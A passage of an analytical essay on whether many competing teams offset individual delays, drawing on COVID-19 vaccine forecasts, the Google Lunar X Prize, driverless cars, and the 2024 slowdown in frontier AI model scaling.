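The best single candidate, from the Chinese company Sinovac, won approval by September 2023 in 35% of the simulations. Pfizer-BioNTech's did so in 30% and Moderna's in about 20%. Yet at least one of the 235 candidates succeeded in 99.6% of them. The chance of a first approval was 1.7% by the end of 2020, 14% by the end of January 2021, 50% by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of 2021.

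Correlation had little effect on these results. McDonnell and colleagues searched their simulations for six candidates that were unlikely to all fail together, and at least one of the six succeeded 85.7% of the time. If the six failures were independent, the figure would be 86.1%. A rough calculation for the whole field, using the average approval rate for each class of developer, gives 99.6% with or without correlation. The platforms were unlikely to all fail together because nothing in the model could make a COVID-19 vaccine impossible. The study mentions such dangers, including a large mutation of the virus.

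Errors that affected every candidate mattered far more. In a pessimistic version, the researchers lowered all the chances of success by one standard deviation and made every phase 1.5 times as long. The median date of the first approval moved to April 2022, and the chance of any approval within three years fell to just over 80%. In an optimistic version, with the changes reversed, the median was January 2021, 15 months earlier. Both versions had the same 235 candidates, so having many teams does little to protect a forecast from a mistake about how hard the problem is.

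### Checking the forecast

The study counted only full or conditional approval by a regulator that the World Health Organization classed as stringent. The British authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the American one on 11 December were for emergency use, so neither counted. But Switzerland had no legal way to approve a vaccine for emergency use, as the Swiss government's *Benefits and risks of Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) explained. On 19 December its regulator, Swissmedic (2020), announced that it had authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine under the ordinary procedure, the world's first such authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine. Two days later the European Commission (2020) granted it a conditional authorisation, which also counted.

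An event with a forecast probability of 1.7% happened with 12 days to spare. One such event cannot show that the probability was wrong, but it is a reason to check the inputs, and those for the regulator's review were probably mistaken. In the model, the review was set to begin a month after phase 3 ended, and the experts expected it to take about three months. But Swissmedic received the application in October, before Pfizer had announced any results from its large trial, and reviewed the data as they came in. Phase 3 was also close to the experts' best case. Pfizer's large trial began on 27 July and produced its first results three and a half months later.

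### When candidates share a technology

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), written by economists who advised governments on buying vaccines, uses a simpler model with a stronger shared risk. In the model, a candidate succeeds only if a vaccine against the virus is feasible at all and the platform, the subcategory within the platform, and the candidate itself all work. Success includes making the vaccine on a large scale soon after approval.

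In August 2020 Ahuja and colleagues put the chance that a vaccine was feasible at 0.9. They gave RNA a 0.6 chance of working as a platform, DNA 0.4 and the older platforms 0.8. They gave each subcategory a 0.8 chance and a candidate already in phase 3 a 0.5 chance. On these estimates, an RNA vaccine in phase 3 had a 21.6% chance of success (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

Suppose a government backs five such vaccines. The table shows how much the chance of at least one success depends on what the vaccines share. The last column gives their effective number, which is how many independent vaccines would have the same chance of at least one success.

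| Five candidates in phase 3 | Calculation | Chance of at least one success | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one RNA subcategory | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵) | 42% | 2.2 |
| On five platforms, each with the RNA figures | 0.9 × (1 − 0.76⁵) | 67% | 4.6 |
| Fully independent | 1 − 0.784⁵ | 70% | 5 |

(In the second row, 0.76 is the chance that a candidate fails even though a vaccine is feasible, or 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5. In the third, 0.784 is 1 − 0.216.)

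Five vaccines of the same type are only slightly more likely to produce a success than two independent ones. Adding more of that type barely helps, because the chance of success can never exceed 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43%. Five vaccines on different platforms do nearly as well as five independent ones, since they share only the 10% risk that no vaccine is possible. That risk limits the chance of success to 90%, however many candidates and platforms there are. The 99.6% that McDonnell and colleagues found exceeds this limit because their model does not include that risk.

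The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines share a subcategory because both wrapped their RNA in tiny droplets of fat. By the same figures, if one succeeded, the other's estimated chance of success would rise from 22% to 50%, and if it failed, the other's would fall to 14%.

In early 2021, Ahuja and colleagues noted that several vaccine candidates had succeeded, including some on the untried RNA platform. They thought this might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated either the candidates' chances of success or the correlation between them. They added that, with so many successes, spreading the money across platforms had not proved critical, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

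### Winners, latecomers and failures

By the autumn of 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, had agreements with the developers of six vaccines. All six eventually won authorisation from a major regulator, but the last authorisation came almost two years after the first.

| Vaccine | Platform | First authorisation in Britain, the EU or the US | Days after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
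| Pfizer-BioNTech | RNA | 2 December 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna | RNA | 18 December 2020 | 16 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 30 December 2020 | 28 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 27 February 2021 | 87 |
| Novavax | Protein subunit | 20 December 2021 | 383 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein subunit | 10 November 2022 | 708 |

The two slowest vaccines used protein subunits, the platform that the experts had liked best. Ten of the 14 who gave McDonnell and colleagues numerical ratings put it first or joint first. Novavax had good trial results in January 2021 but spent most of the year dealing with manufacturing problems. Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, had planned to have their vaccine available by mid-2021. In December 2020 they announced a delay, because the first version produced too weak an immune response in older people.

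Other well-known companies never got a vaccine approved. Merck, which had made the first Ebola vaccine, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 after weak results in early trials. CureVac, a German pioneer of RNA medicine, reported in June 2021 that its vaccine was only 48% effective and later withdrew it from review.

A government that had picked one of the six vaccines in the table at random would have waited 204 days longer, on average, than one that had backed them all. With two vaccines, the extra wait would have averaged 47 days, and with three, 13 days. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from the second and third teams, although more were useful as insurance. This calculation excludes Merck and CureVac, and a government that had relied on either alone would have had no vaccine.

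The six successes are also evidence that something the vaccines had in common helped them all. In the simulations by McDonnell and colleagues, an average of 1.43 of these six vaccines, or about 24%, won approval by September 2023. If each had an independent 24% chance, all six would succeed about once in 5,500 tries. By that date, all six had won the kind of approval the study counted. It is much more likely that the experts had underestimated every candidate's chances, because the virus was easier to vaccinate against than they thought.

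### Causes that sped up every team

*Pandemic preparedness and response* reports that the first authorisation came 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus's genome. The six vaccines in the table took 530 days on average, or about a year and a half. A simple vaccine normally takes 9.4 years. By this rough measure, causes common to all the teams made development about 6.5 times as fast as usual, and having six teams let the first one finish about 1.6 times as fast as the average.

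The comparison is crude. Later developers had less reason to hurry once other vaccines were available, and they found it harder to recruit unvaccinated volunteers for new trials, so the 1.6 may be too high. But it also leaves out the teams that failed, which may make it too low. The two factors may not be independent either, since competition probably made each company work faster. These problems are far too small to account for the gap between 6.5 and 1.6.

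Part of the head start came from earlier research. The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed pointed to work on the related diseases SARS and MERS, and to how well scientists understood the spike protein on the virus's surface, which many of the vaccines targeted. Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used a stabilised form of the spike that came out of research on MERS, so much of what these teams had in common predated the race.

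Companies also saved time by overlapping steps that they normally take one after another. Six of the 235 candidates were in all three phases of trials at once, and another 11 had combined the first two. Regulators also overlapped steps in their reviews. Companies usually avoid overlapping steps because it is expensive if a vaccine fails, but in 2020 governments were willing to bear much of the risk.

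The effect of public money on the speed of the first authorisation is less clear. Moderna received $472 million from the US government on the day its phase 3 trial began, according to the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Pfizer, which finished first, built its factories at its own risk, and the US government paid it only for finished doses. Money had a clearer effect on supply. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that building factories before approval would let the US finish vaccinating in July 2021 instead of October.

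The pandemic itself sped up the trials. A phase 3 trial can show whether a vaccine works only after enough volunteers have caught the disease. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases, has 15,000 people on a placebo, and tests a vaccine so effective that nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group. If 0.25% of that group fall ill each month, the trial takes four months. If infections double, it takes two months, and so does every similar trial in the same area. Infections in the US rose steeply in the autumn of 2020, while the leading companies were waiting for cases.

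In the model by McDonnell and colleagues, events that affected all phase 3 trials at once could only slow them down. In reality, shared causes can also speed trials up, and in 2020 most of them helped. A high correlation between teams is therefore not enough reason to expect the first team to finish late. One also has to know what the teams share and whether it is likely to help or hinder them.

Some setbacks that year affected only one developer. AstraZeneca paused its phase 3 trial over a safety concern on 8 September, and Johnson & Johnson paused its own on 12 October, while the RNA vaccine trials continued. Both paused vaccines used viral vectors, the platform on which the experts expected one vaccine's result to be most informative about the others.

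Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July, announced their first results a week apart in November, and received US authorisation a week apart. Without Pfizer-BioNTech, Americans would have had their first vaccine only seven days later. This small gap suggests that neither was delayed much by problems of its own, which makes sense because they shared a platform, a target, a regulator and a wave of infections. CureVac shared most of these too, but it used a lower dose and chemically unmodified RNA, and new variants had evolved by the time of its trial.

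## The Google Lunar X Prize, 2007 to 2018

The Google Lunar X Prize drew about 30 teams, but none launched a spacecraft in the more than ten years it ran. If having many teams makes up for the delays of each one, the contest should have had a winner. By contrast, more than 200 groups tried to make a COVID-19 vaccine, and the first succeeded within a year.

### The contest

The X Prize Foundation (later XPRIZE), a non-profit that runs technology contests, announced the Google-funded prize in September 2007. Teams had to raise at least 90% of their money from private sources. To win, a team had to land a spacecraft on the Moon, travel at least 500 metres across the surface, and send back video and pictures. The first team to do this would receive $20 million and the second $5 million. Another $5 million was for further achievements, such as surviving the two-week lunar night.

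The original rules, published in the X Prize Foundation's *Google Sponsors Lunar X PRIZE to Create a Space Race* (2007), would reduce the grand prize to $15 million after 2012 and end the contest after 2014. The foundation moved the end to December 2015, then to December 2016. In May 2015 it offered another year if at least one team could prove by the end of 2015 that it had booked a launch. SpaceIL, an Israeli team, did so that October. The last extension, in August 2017, gave teams until 31 March 2018 to complete their missions. On 23 January 2018 the foundation announced that no team would launch in time.

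Even the organisers had thought teams were unlikely to meet the first date. The Space Review's *The Google Lunar X PRIZE at five* (2012) quotes a blog post by Will Pomerantz, who used to direct the foundation's space projects. He recalled that in 2007 they saw a "remote possibility" that, if everything went right, some team might be only months from a launch attempt by September 2012. That best case fell at about the time the grand prize was due to shrink.

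### How the field shrank

Xconomy's *In Google's Moon Race, Teams Face a Reckoning* (2012) reports that 33 teams registered, but Spaceflight Now's *Organizers confirm no teams will win Google Lunar X Prize* (2018) reports 29. By April 2012, 26 were left, and Xconomy judged that only a handful had both the engineers and the fundraising ability to win. In a survey by the organisers, 12 of the 26 had raised less than a quarter of the money they thought they needed.

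| Date | Teams in the contest | Teams with a launch contract |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 25 | 2 (announced) |
| About January 2015 | 18 | 0 (verified by the organisers) |
| Start of January 2017 | 16 | 5 (verified by the organisers) |
| After 24 January 2017 | 5 | 5 (verified by the organisers) |

The two teams with contracts in 2012 were Barcelona Moon Team and Astrobotic, a company from Carnegie Mellon University, and neither reached the final. IEEE Spectrum's *The XPrize's Lunar Deadline Looms* reported that no team had shown the organisers proof of a ride to space by the contest's original deadline.

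### The five finalists

According to GeekWire, all five finalists still said in August 2017 that they could launch by the end of the year. Five months later, their position was as follows.

| Finalist | What it had built | Planned launch | Why it did not fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceIL (Israel) | A partly assembled lander | Shared SpaceX Falcon 9 | It was short of money and had months of testing to do |
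| Moon Express (US) | A lander still in development | Rocket Lab's Electron | The rocket first reached orbit in January 2018, and the lander was not ready |
| TeamIndus (India) | An unfinished lander and rover | Indian government rocket | It ran short of money and lost its launch |
| Hakuto (Japan) | A finished 4 kg rover | A place on TeamIndus's lander | TeamIndus lost its launch |
| Synergy Moon (international) | A rover, with few details published | Neptune, a rocket by one of its member companies | The rocket had never flown |

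SpaceIL's plans went wrong as the planning fallacy would suggest. Around the start of 2015 it had raised $36 million, and its director of business development told IEEE Spectrum that this was enough to get to the Moon. In December 2017 it was looking for another $30 million. SpaceNews (2018) reported that, even with the money, SpaceIL's leaders did not expect to be ready until later in 2018.

Hakuto was the best prepared team. It had raised the roughly $10 million it needed, tested its rover and shipped it to India, according to Physics Today's *Google Lunar X Prize hopefuls struggle to lift off* (2018). But it depended on a rival's spacecraft to land, so both teams would fail if that spacecraft did. Astrobotic had earlier offered to carry rovers for more than half of the remaining teams. If they had all accepted, one crash would have eliminated most of the field.

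### Obstacles common to all the teams

Most of the finalists had budgets more than double the $20 million grand prize, according to Physics Today. The Space Review put the cost of a mission at $60 million to $100 million. Investors therefore needed a reason besides the prize to fund a team, and the recession that began soon after the prize was announced made investors harder to find. In 2010 NASA cancelled its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, which had been one reason to expect customers there.

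The launch was a bottleneck because it cost between $10 million and $60 million, and a team had to reserve it two to three years ahead and pay much of the price up front. To fly by the end of 2014, a team needed a booking by about the end of 2012. Sharing a rocket was cheaper, but the owners of the main cargo disliked having a lander full of fuel beside it, and SpaceIL's lander was about 80% fuel.

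Teams also needed government permission, because an international treaty requires governments to authorise private space missions. The US had no procedure for approving a private mission to the Moon until Moon Express applied. The company received approval in 2016.

The number of teams may have been an obstacle. Fred Bourgeois, who led a team called FREDNET, told Xconomy that anyone without $30 million "shouldn't even start". He also complained that his team was competing with the X Prize Foundation for the same donors. By XPRIZE's count, the teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million, including $90 million that went to Hakuto's parent company, ispace, in December 2017 for later missions. The remaining $210 million would have paid for two or three complete missions, but across 33 teams it came to an average of about $6 million, a fifth of Bourgeois's minimum. This is the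 earlier problem of dividing a fixed supply when each team needs a minimum amount to be of any use. In practice nobody could have pooled the money, since donors who wanted to see an Israeli lander on the Moon had little reason to pay for an American one.

Other problems were specific to individual teams. Moon Express and Synergy Moon had chosen rockets that had not yet flown, while SpaceIL and TeamIndus had chosen proven ones. SpaceIL had joined on the last day of registration, with no experience with Moon rovers. With enough well-prepared teams, some of the delays from these problems would have cancelled out, but those from the cost and timing of a launch would not have.

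### After the deadline

SpaceIL launched its lander, Beresheet, in February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon that April. SpaceIL's chief executive had told Smithsonian magazine (*Will Anyone Win the Google Lunar XPRIZE?*, 2017) that the team would launch only when it thought its chance of success was above 70%. Landers built by ispace crashed in April 2023 and June 2025. Astrobotic, which had left the contest in December 2016, launched its Peregrine lander in January 2024, but its propulsion system failed soon afterwards and it never attempted a landing. No other entrant has launched a lander.

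Firefly Aerospace, a Texas company that had not entered the contest, made what Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, calls the first completely successful commercial landing. Its Blue Ghost lander touched down on 2 March 2025. This was 12 years and 2 months after the first deadline for the full grand prize, and 10 years and 2 months after the contest was originally due to end. The first deadline had allowed 5.3 years from the announcement, but success took 17.5 years, 3.3 times as long.

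That measure is generous, because NASA paid for Firefly's flight and the lander could not travel across the surface, so it would not have won. By December 2026 no private team had done everything the prize required. Even if any soft landing counted, the date would move up only to February 2024, when a lander from Intuitive Machines, another company from outside the competition, reached the surface and fell over.

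Having several teams did help with launches. All five finalists had promised to launch by the end of 2017. SpaceIL launched 14 months late, ispace launched almost five years late, and the other three never launched. A finalist picked at random would most likely never have launched, so the first of the five did far better than a typical one. But the prize was for landing, and SpaceIL's lander crashed.

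### Entrants with a real chance

If n teams work independently and each has probability p of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance can be low even with 33 entrants if p is small, and most of the entrants had almost no chance of succeeding. The table shows how much the result depends on p.

| Assumed field | Chance of at least one winner |
|---|---|
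| 33 teams with a 10% chance each | 97% |
| 5 teams with a 10% chance each, 28 with none | 41% |
| 2 teams with a 10% chance each, 31 with none | 19% |
| 33 teams with a 0.1% chance each | 3% |

Flyvbjerg's figure for megaprojects suggests a one-in-ten chance for each team, and anyone who applied it to every entrant would have been almost certain that some team would win. If each team's chance were one in a thousand, even a hundred teams would have produced a winner less than 10% of the time. It is therefore more useful to count the teams with a real chance than to count all the entrants. Those are the teams that already have, or can still get in time, everything that takes long to obtain. Outsiders could check this fairly easily by looking at launch contracts. In October 2012 only two teams had announced one, so at most about two could still have met the original end date, and 10% was probably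 too high an estimate of each one's chance.

However, counting only the serious teams did not make forecasts reliable. On 24 January 2017, the day the foundation named the finalists, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Winner in 2017 of the Lunar X-prize?* (2017). Its 41 forecasters put the chance of a winner that year at 39%. Five independent teams with a 9.4% chance each would give the same figure, though the forecasters may not have calculated it that way.

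Hindsight suggests that this was too high. Hakuto could not land without TeamIndus, so there were four separate attempts, and each would have needed about a 12% chance of winning. Five companies have since flown a first commercial lander (SpaceIL, ispace, Astrobotic, Intuitive Machines and Firefly), and only Firefly fully succeeded. If one first attempt in five succeeds, a team with a 12% chance of winning would need an almost 60% chance of launching in time. None of the four launched in time. After leaving the contest, Astrobotic's chief executive, John Thornton, called many of the remaining teams' programmes unrealistic and thought a landing by any of them in 2017 very unlikely.

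### Whether money would have been enough

Lack of money was clearly a large part of the trouble for SpaceIL and TeamIndus. It explains less about Moon Express, which had raised $45 million and had its government's approval but had neither a proven rocket nor a finished lander. ispace planned two missions by 2020 with its $90 million, but the first did not launch until December 2022. These two cases weaken one possible defense of the argument from many teams, which is that thirty teams would have produced a winner if they had been properly funded.

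NASA has since run something close to the experiment by paying companies to carry its instruments to the Moon. It began with an approach it called "shots on goal", accepting that some missions would fail. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) recounts that, of the four missions flown by October 2026, one fully succeeded, one failed before it could attempt a landing, and two toppled over. If each mission had an independent one-in-four chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 68% of the time. Four missions are too few to measure p well, but it was clearly no longer near zero, and several attempts were enough for one success.

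Funding did much less to keep missions on schedule. Thornton expected Astrobotic's first mission to fly in 2019, but it flew in 2024. NASA hoped that four more landers, each from a different company, would launch in 2026, but none had by late October. Three had slipped into 2027, and a NASA official's slides gave January 2027 as the earliest date for the fourth, Griffin-1. Astrobotic began that lander, and its new owner is finishing it. One of the four was waiting for a rocket after an explosion at the launch pad, and another still had no engines.

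## Driverless cars, 2004 to 2026

Whether having many competitors made up for the delays of each driverless-car developer depends on what counts as success. The first public ride with nobody at the wheel came less than a year after the date a typical developer had announced. But nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself anywhere, even though The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* counted nearly three dozen companies working on driverless cars in 2016.

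### Two desert races

In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with no human help. Fifteen vehicles tried. The best, a Hummer from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles, according to DARPA (2006). Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) reports that the Hummer lost its sensors when it broke off its front fender, which left it only satellite navigation to steer by. It then veered off the course and got stuck on a rock, and rubber torn from its tyres caught fire.

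DARPA held a second race on 8 October 2005, over a 132-mile course with a $2 million prize. This time five of the 23 starters finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

The larger field in 2005 does not explain the difference. That year, 22% of starters finished. If each of the 15 starters in 2004 had independently had the same chance, the probability of at least one finishing would have been 97%. Since none finished, the teams' individual chances must have been far lower in 2004.

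Most of the improvement was in software, since DARPA judged that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically capable of finishing. *Toward Robotic Cars* (Thrun, 2010) explains one of Stanley's methods. The car's lasers could detect obstacles only about 26 metres ahead, which left too little time to avoid them. So the software learned the colour and texture of nearby ground that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for similar ground much farther away in the camera image. It repeated this ten times a second. With this method, Stanley could drive safely at almost 40 miles per hour.

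Stanford's team had formed only in July 2004, after the first race. By December it was testing a rough version of the whole system, and the car later drove many hundreds of miles by itself. DARPA also helped the teams learn from each other by holding a conference for them and publishing a technical paper from each semi-finalist. It selected teams more strictly too, from 195 applicants.

The four fastest cars all took less than seven and a half hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, and they finished within about 37 minutes of each other. The close finish is weak evidence of shared methods, even though two of the four cars came from the same Carnegie Mellon team. DARPA had set speed limits along the route, and a car that kept to them needed about six hours, so cars with quite different software would also have finished close together. The rest of the field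 was far more spread out, and the median vehicle stopped after 26 miles.

The hardware provides better evidence of copying. Team DAD, which came twelfth in 2005, had built a rotating unit with 64 laser sensors. In 2007 DARPA held a 60-mile race through the streets of a mock city, with other traffic. Stanford's new car, which came second, had a rotating laser with 64 scan lines as its main sensor.

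### The announced dates

Google started its driverless car project in 2009. In September 2012, its co-founder Sergey Brin said people would be able to try the cars within five years, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). Carmakers including Nissan (2013) and Ford (2016) soon announced their own dates in press releases. General Motors, which had bought the driverless car company Cruise, planned to have fleets of driverless taxis by 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2017).

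Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would be able to drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" on the wheel (BusinessLIVE, *All new Tesla models will be able to be self-driving*, 2016). The fuller quotation in Inverse shows that he was describing a goal for one demonstration drive. In April 2019 he predicted driverless taxis for the following year (Deccan Chronicle, 2019).

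| Company and date of promise | Promise | At the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | People can experience the cars within five years | No public rides without a test driver | Public driverless rides from October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" models by 2020 | Driver assistance that a person must supervise | No driverless car on sale |
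| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 | No such car | Argo AI, the developer it funded, closed in October 2022 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive | A new promise in 2019 |
| GM, November 2017 | Commercial fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | No public service | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
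| Tesla, April 2019 | Taxis without drivers in some US markets in 2020 | No such service | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat |

These dates were typical of the industry. *Elon Musk says fully self-driving Tesla cars already being built*, an October 2016 news article archived by News Sniffer, reported that Tesla's rivals expected to have autonomous cars by 2019 or 2021.

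### A ride in one district

The least demanding milestone is a ride open to the public, in one district, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reached it in Phoenix on 8 October 2020. The median of the five companies' original deadlines was GM's, at the end of 2019. Waymo was about nine months later than that, although GM had promised something harder.

Even this milestone has several possible dates. In November 2017, six weeks after the end of Brin's five years, Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo had taken the test driver out of some minivans in part of Phoenix. The company opened a taxi service with safety drivers in 2018, according to New Atlas' *Waymo finally opens fully driverless taxi service to public*. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that driverless rides began in the summer of 2019 for a few hundred selected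 customers, who had agreed not to discuss them publicly. In 2020, Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening driverless rides to the public. Until then, only 5% to 10% of its rides that year had been fully driverless. Brin was six weeks, almost two years or three years too optimistic, depending on which event counts as people being able to experience the technology.

The service was also smaller than Waymo had planned. In 2017, the company expected to eventually cover about 600 square miles of Phoenix. Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers* put the driverless area in 2020 at about 50 square miles, with a fleet of more than 300 minivans. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) makes clear, however, that no human was controlling the cars remotely.

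Having many competitors probably did little to bring this date forward. Waymo had started early, and Brin said in 2012 that he had seen nobody else get as far. Unless competition made Waymo hurry, the first public ride would have come on the same day if Waymo had been the only developer. Its rivals were more valuable as backups in case Waymo failed. Cruise, the next American company to open driverless rides to the public, did so 16 months after Waymo.

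### Several cities, or anywhere

GM promised a commercial service in several cities by the end of 2019, which gave it 25 months. Cruise expanded from San Francisco to Phoenix and Austin in December 2022. Waymo, already in Phoenix, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. Depending on which of these counts as the industry's first success, it came 61 or 68 months after GM's promise, and three years or more than three and a half years after GM's deadline.

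Suppose 35 developers each had an independent one-in-ten chance, as for Flyvbjerg's megaprojects, of running such a service by the end of 2021. The chance that all of them would miss that date would be only 2.5%, yet all of them did. Either something held them all back, or most had a chance far below one in ten, and probably both are true. Many of the 35 were probably never close, like most entrants for the lunar prize.

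The most demanding milestone is a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can. Musk came closest to promising this. Fortune (2019) reports that he expected more than a million Teslas to have the necessary technology by the middle of 2020, which a software update would turn on. Tesla was still telling its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. By December 2026 no company offered a car that met this milestone, so the delay is still growing.

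The results differ so much partly because a company can choose where to attempt the first milestone. It can pick a district with wide roads and good weather, map it in detail and leave out difficult streets. It can then repeat the process in other cities, which takes time and money but may need no new invention. A car that can drive anywhere has to handle the difficult places too.

### Shared and separate setbacks

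Rare situations caused trouble for every developer. Thrun, who led Stanford's team, wrote that none of the DARPA races had tested how cars react to changes such as new roads, moved lanes and construction zones. Brin said in 2012 that Google's software still needed a person to take over in construction zones. Having more teams does not make these situations rarer or examples of them easier to collect, though a team can learn from another's published solution.

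Proving that the cars are safe also takes time. Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said that when the company could take the driver out would depend on safety (Vanian, 2017). In 2012 Google's cars had driven about 50,000 miles without a person having to step in for safety, but Brin said this was not good enough.

A driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 214 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that its death rate is below the human average. Thrun gives 42,000 road deaths a year in the US, where people drive about three trillion miles a year, so there is one death for every 71 million miles. A fleet that drives N miles without a death could still have a true rate as high as 3/N deaths per mile, so N must be about three times 71 million. If 300 minivans each drove 200 miles a day, they would take almost ten years to cover that distance.

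Copying does not shorten this step, because one company's driving record is weak evidence about another company's software. The step would have delayed every company if regulators had required it, but Waymo opened its service long before it had driven that far.

Regulation delayed some projects more than others. A 2012 California law required a person at the wheel during tests and gave the state until January 2015 to write further rules. Waymo opened its first driverless service in Arizona instead, so California's rules did not hold back the first company to launch one.

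The expense of developing robotaxis affected every company. When GM gave up on them, it cited the time and money needed to expand in an "increasingly competitive" market, according to S&P Global, so competition was one reason it stopped.

Cruise also had a setback of its own. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while Waymo kept operating. Cruise never recovered, although its cars had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver. Argo AI had closed a year before the accident, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. The loss of funding was partly specific to Argo, since other developers kept their investors, but the high costs and distant profits that discouraged Argo's owners affected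 the whole industry.

### Late 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas in the US, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports 15 metropolitan areas. The company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is good evidence for the places where Waymo drives, though the analysis is the company's own and cannot show how the cars would do elsewhere.

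Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its service areas when California banned its driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. Three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zones. After the ban, it suspended freeway rides in every market. It still tests on freeways with people behind the wheel, and its taxis still run on city streets.

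Construction zones were still a reason to keep driverless cars off some roads fourteen years after Brin spoke about them. Thrun, a leading expert, had also expected such cars to take over on highways first, because limited-access highways are "by far the easiest environments for robotic driving", but driverless taxis spread through city streets before highways. Freeways have fewer kinds of situations, but a mistake at high speed is more dangerous.

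### What each side takes from the case

Sceptics of short AI forecasts often cite driverless cars as a warning. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) argues that many executives and engineers wrongly predicted widespread driverless cars, and that some companies, such as Cruise, have given up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can think, learn and solve problems as people do.) Bouchard concludes that people should doubt claims that AI will soon do much more than drive. The missed dates for cars that can drive anywhere are fair evidence for this. But Bouchard leaves out Waymo, which by then was carrying paying passengers in several cities, and one company's failure is weak evidence of when the first of many will succeed.

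People who expect rapid progress can cite Waymo's growth and crash record, but they tend to leave out that Waymo chooses its streets, that remote staff can advise its cars in unclear situations, and that even Waymo, the leader, took eight years to do what it had expected to do within five. In a comment on Bouchard's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites a different precedent, large language models, which few people took seriously in 2018 and which could pass very difficult exams seven years later. He uses this to argue for a wider range of possible dates, which is easier to defend than a forecast of an early date.

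Neither precedent shows how reliable an AI system has to be before it is useful. A car has to be almost faultless before it can carry the public without a driver, but a research system can make many mistakes and still save time if people can find them easily. The long delay between a good demonstration and a dependable service is therefore more relevant to AI that must work unsupervised than to AI whose results someone checks.

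## Frontier AI models that ran late, 2024 and 2026

AI labs have run late at the same time twice in recent years. In late 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all getting smaller improvements than they had hoped from training bigger models. A new training method from OpenAI provided another way to improve models, and its main rivals had similar models within six months. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed models for safety reasons. Having many labs helped with the first delay because only one of them had to find a new method, but it helps with the second only if some labs don't postpone their models.

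### Disappointing results in 2024

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Labs build one in stages, the first and largest of which is *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and hoped for another big leap from a larger model, which its staff called Orion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, expected to see Orion around mid-2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024).

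On 9 November 2024, The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought Orion was better with language but not reliably better at tasks such as coding. Four days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* cited sources who said that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Both articles relied on unnamed sources, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another lab, told Reuters on the record that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

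The companies disclosed little. Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Anthropic referred Bloomberg to an interview in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the trend of models improving with size was only an observed regularity, though he would bet on it continuing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall".

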